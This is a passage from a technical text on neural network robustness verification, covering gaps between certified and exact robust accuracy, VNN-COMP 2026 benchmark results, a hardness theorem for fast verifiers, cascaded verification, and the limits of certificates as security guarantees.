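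Even complete verifiers can fail to settle how networks rank by robustness. For one VNN-COMP benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The upper end of each range below is the certified accuracy plus the percentage of images that timed out.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Certified | Timeouts | Exact robust accuracy |
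|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | seven-layer | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| | wide seven-layer | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | seven-layer | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| | wide seven-layer | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | seven-layer | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| | wide seven-layer | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The ranges overlap in all three pairs. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is 5.76 points higher than the wide network's. If the same share of timed-out inputs is robust on both networks, the wide network is more robust when that share exceeds about 74%.

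### Arguing from small networks to large ones

Suppose a developer has trained a large network by some method and wants to trust its certified accuracy as an estimate. The measurements on small networks suggest an argument with three premises:

1. On small networks trained by this method, the cheap verifier's gap is small.
2. Larger networks trained by the method resemble the small ones in their share of unstable ReLUs and in the tightness of their bounds.
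3. The radius and the verifier are comparable.

The conclusion would be that the gap is small on the large network too.

The evidence for small gaps on small networks comes from a biased sample. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, the MILP solver finished on every network trained with Wong and Kolter's bounds, but reached its one-hour limit on those trained normally or with PGD. Complete verifiers use quickly computed bounds to prune their search, so they tend to finish when those bounds are tight. Networks whose gaps are known exactly are therefore likely to have smaller gaps than the rest.

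Small networks can also have large gaps. The 2026 competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool by Kaulen. It tries PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of them settles the instance. On six benchmarks, the complete tools settled every instance, so we can count the true properties that SuperSimple failed to prove.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Properties that hold | Proved by SuperSimple | Missed |
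|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 161 | 61% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 54 | 61% |
| Aircraft taxiing control (LinearizeNN) | 203,000 | 59 | 14 | 76% |
| Networks altered to be harder (ReluSplitter) | 13,000–625,000 | 96 | 28 | 71% |
| Shifted MNIST digits | 342,000–855,000 | 64 | 53 | 17% |
| Malware classification | 102,000–1.5 million | 121 | 120 | 1% |

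The sentence classifiers have one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and SuperSimple fails to verify most of the properties that hold for them. On the malware classifiers, which are up to several hundred times larger, it fails to verify one such property. A small network can therefore have a large gap. These results don't show that larger networks are easier to verify, because the benchmarks also differ in their properties and input regions.

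Some benchmarks are biased in the opposite direction. The competition's CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets leave out images that CROWN can verify, because their designers wanted hard instances. SuperSimple proved nothing on either set, but a set without CROWN's successes can't be used to estimate its gap.

The name of a training method is often too vague for this argument. "Adversarially trained" describes both a CIFAR-10 network with 50 neurons, where CROWN's gap was 4 to 7 points, and the MNIST network above, where it was 37 to 55 points. When Salman and colleagues trained the same MNIST architecture at radius 0.03 and tested it at the same radius, the gap was only 7.6 to 9.2 points. Names of certified training methods have the same problem. Kaulen and colleagues found that the settings with the most influence on SABR's ordinary and certified accuracy included the size of the small box, the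 strength of the attack, and how far the training radius exceeded the test radius. A developer who retunes these settings for a larger network is no longer using quite the same method.

It is also uncertain whether larger networks resemble smaller ones. In the MTL-IBP table above, widening the network more than doubled the timeouts on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 but left them unchanged at 8/255. Timeouts are only an indirect sign of loose bounds, and differences in tuning may have contributed. Still, the contrast suggests that a resemblance at one radius may not hold at another.

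A developer can at least check this premise on the large network by estimating its share of unstable ReLUs and computing local τ. Neither quantity determines the gap, but a large change in either is a warning that the premise may not hold.

Ordinary accuracy and attack results are no substitute for such checks, because two networks can compute the same function and still have different gaps. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, exploits this to make benchmarks harder. It makes stable neurons unstable without changing what the network computes. A simple example shows that this is possible. A neuron whose input z always lies between 1 and 3 outputs z. The expression

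2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. At z = 2, the triangle relaxation allows this expression to take any value from 1.5 to 2.5. The exact robust accuracy of the two versions is identical, so only the weights reveal the difference.

The remaining premise, about the radius and the verifier, is harder to satisfy than it looks. In the first layer, a radius of ε can shift a neuron's input by ε times the sum of its absolute weights. With more pixels there are more weights to sum, so the same radius can produce a different shift. A fairer comparison would use radii at which similar shares of images survive attack, because the gap rises and then falls as the radius grows. The verifier also tends to change with network size. The full LP calculation is impractical on a large network, so a developer would use CROWN or interval bounds, and a small LP gap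 on a small network is weak evidence about their gaps.

### What the hardness theorem leaves open

Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep the ratio of true to certified radius below roughly ln n on every network. This is a worst-case result, so it does not by itself show that fast bounds must get worse whenever networks grow.

The exact limit is (1 − o(1)) ln n, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. It applies to perturbations measured in the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. ln n is about 9.2 for 10,000 neurons and 13.8 for a million.

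The proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every element. Earlier work had shown that it is hard to approximate set cover to better than a logarithmic factor. Weng and colleagues translate set-cover problems into ReLU networks, so a good enough robustness verifier would also approximate set cover more closely than that result allows. Under a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, they also rule out some algorithms slower than polynomial time, namely those whose running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than nᶜ, for some fixed c between 0 and 1.

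None of this rules out tight certificates on trained networks. The theorem implies only that each fast algorithm gives loose bounds on some networks, and those networks encode set-cover problems rather than classify digits. Training can also make a network easy to certify. The theorem is asymptotic, so it gives no minimum ratio for any particular network, and it does not cover l-infinity balls. When Weng and colleagues compared their fast bounds with exact l-infinity distortions on small networks, the ratio was between 2 and 3.

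The theorem also sets no upper limit on the ratio, which may be far above ln n for a particular verifier on a trained network. Even a modest ratio can produce a large accuracy gap if the chosen radius lies between the certified and true radii of many images. Neither the theorem nor the argument from small networks replaces measurements on the large network itself.

### Checks on the large network

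The simplest check is to run an attack alongside the incomplete verifier. Exact robust accuracy lies between the two results, so the difference between them is an upper limit on the gap. On the ImageNet network of Gowal and colleagues, this limit was 2.99 points, and finding it required no comparison with smaller networks.

Comparing two such ranges can also show which model is more robust. If one model's certified accuracy is higher than the share of images that survive attack on the other, the first is certainly more robust on those images. Otherwise the ranges don't determine the order, however far apart the certified accuracies are.

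When the range is too wide, a complete verifier can narrow it by checking a random sample, most efficiently one drawn only from images that are neither certified nor successfully attacked. Suppose that, out of 10,000 test images, an incomplete verifier certifies 5,000 and the network misclassifies 2,000, with or without an attack, leaving 3,000 undecided. A complete verifier examines 200 of these at random, proves 120 robust, finds counterexamples for 40 and times out on 40. Apart from sampling error, between 60% and 80% of the undecided images are therefore robust, which puts the gap between 18 and 24 points. The sampling error at each end is about 2 points at the 95% confidence level. It would have been more than 6 points for a sample of 200 from the whole test set, because most of the sampled images would already have been decided.

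The sample has to be random for this to work. Kaulen's VNN-COMP benchmark uses ten images for each of the six networks in the table above, but he chose them by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them, and α,β-CROWN had timed out on three of every ten. In the competition, it settled 38 of the 60. The benchmark is a useful test of a verifier's speed, but this result can't be read as the networks' accuracy.

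Another way to narrow the range is a cascade, which tries verifiers from fastest to slowest and stops at the first certificate. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) gives an MNIST example with a verifier based on linear programming and one based on semidefinite programming. The linear method certified 14% of images. The semidefinite method, used alone, certified 22% in 156 minutes. Together they certified 36% in 72 minutes. At most 48% of the images could be robust, so the cascade narrowed the range to 12 points, from 26 with the semidefinite method alone.

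The 36% is exactly the sum of the two separate results, which implies that no image received a certificate from both methods. This is odd, since the semidefinite method is supposed to be tighter and should have certified many of the same images. Maleki and colleagues explain that its solver failed to converge on some inputs. At least part of the improvement therefore came from working around solver failures, and another implementation might show less improvement.

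They also apply the idea within a single slow verifier, adding its constraints in stages and checking for a certificate after each stage. In their experiments, cascading reduced running time by up to about 90%. They describe the method as independent of how the network was trained, which is true in that it can run on any network. But if every verifier in the cascade is loose on a network, the cascade will be loose too.

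Kaulen and colleagues use a cascade of verifiers to choose between networks. Their automatic search scored each candidate with interval bounds, used CROWN-IBP and then CROWN on the images still uncertified, and sent only the most promising candidates to α,β-CROWN. This made it feasible to test hundreds of settings, but the search could discard a network that the complete verifier would have ranked first. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the search favoured candidates with at least 40% certified accuracy under the incomplete verifiers. CROWN-IBP certifies only 23.31% on the MTL-IBP network from CTBENCH, so that network would have reached 40% only if CROWN had certified many more images.

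Kaulen and colleagues also tested how much the final comparison depended on the time limit. Lowering it from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image did not change which CIFAR-10 networks offered the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. For the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, it cut the total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours. On TinyImageNet, keeping the same selection required a limit of 250 seconds. The order of these networks by certified accuracy was therefore stable long before the verifier had settled every image. It may still differ from their exact order, since the longer limit also left images unresolved. They conclude that research on certified training should aim for networks that can be verified quickly, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

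### How large a network can complete verifiers handle?

The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 was VGGNet-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances for this network. Vibecheck, a new verifier its developers wrote with an AI coding agent over two months, proved 16. The organisers allowed six hours in total, an average of 20 minutes per instance.

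Those 18 proofs establish robustness only for the 18 cases they cover. The perturbations range from a single pixel to the whole image, and Ladner and colleagues do not break the results down by type. A change to one pixel leaves most of the network's inputs fixed, which makes verification much easier. The results therefore don't give the network's robust accuracy at any standard radius, or the gap of a verifier that uses less compute.

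Parameter count is generally a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Five tools settled every instance on a set of networks that have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. On two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 instances under a time limit of 100 seconds. The benchmark's designers had already removed the instances that simple linear bounds could prove. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the competition has no independent way to confirm the additional ones, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

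The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet results are more informative for measuring gaps. The residual networks in these benchmarks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and were trained with CROWN bounds. α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 CIFAR-100 instances, and Vibecheck settled 178 of 200 TinyImageNet instances. The benchmark excludes images that CROWN can verify, so each of α,β-CROWN's 127 robustness proofs on CIFAR-100 is for an image that CROWN could not verify. Complete verifiers can therefore reveal loose bounds on networks with millions of parameters, at least after certified training. Measuring the whole gap would also require a random sample of images.

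### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Even a verifier with no gap would leave some security questions unanswered. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security and may create a false sense of safety.

They mainly argue that a certificate guarantees less once a model is in use. On a labelled test set, we know the correct class, so a certificate rules out a wrong answer within the radius. In deployment nobody knows the correct class, so the certificate guarantees only that the network gives the same answer throughout the ball, and that answer may be wrong. An attacked input can also receive a certificate. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same answer would be certified everywhere despite being useless.

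This objection does not affect certified accuracy on a test set, which counts only correctly classified images. It is also weaker when attackers stay within the certified radius. Suppose an attacker moves a clean input by at most ε and the resulting input has a certificate of radius ε. The clean input lies within that radius, so the network gives both inputs the same label, which is wrong only if the network was already wrong on the clean input. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant for attackers within the certified limit, but they are concerned that real attackers may not stay within it.

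Attackers can, for example, measure the size of a change differently from the certificate. A Euclidean certificate of radius 1 on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, rules out all l-infinity attacks only up to size 1/√3072, or about 0.018. An l-infinity certificate of radius 8/255 doesn't cover turning a single black pixel white, even though the rest of the image stays the same. Such certificates usually don't cover rotations or shifts of the whole image either. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to look for adversarial examples, so they recommend restricting access to the certificates.

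Cullen and colleagues also consider two replies. The first is that any certificate improves security, even if the protection is incomplete. They answer that people may neglect other defences if developers present certificates as guarantees. The second reply is that the methods are still aimed at specialists, who can be expected to know the limits. They answer that non-specialists are often involved in deployment decisions. Both answers are predictions about how people behave, and Cullen and colleagues offer no direct evidence that users of certified models have become careless, though the mathematical limits they describe hold either way.

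They argue that the only reliable, actionable information a certification method currently offers is the absence of a certificate, which marks an input as suspicious. A loose verifier weakens this suggestion because it may also fail to certify most robust inputs. On the MTL-IBP network from CTBENCH, interval bounds leave more than 99% of test images uncertified, so a system that rejected every uncertified input would reject almost all of them, even though at least 64% of the uncertified images are provably robust.
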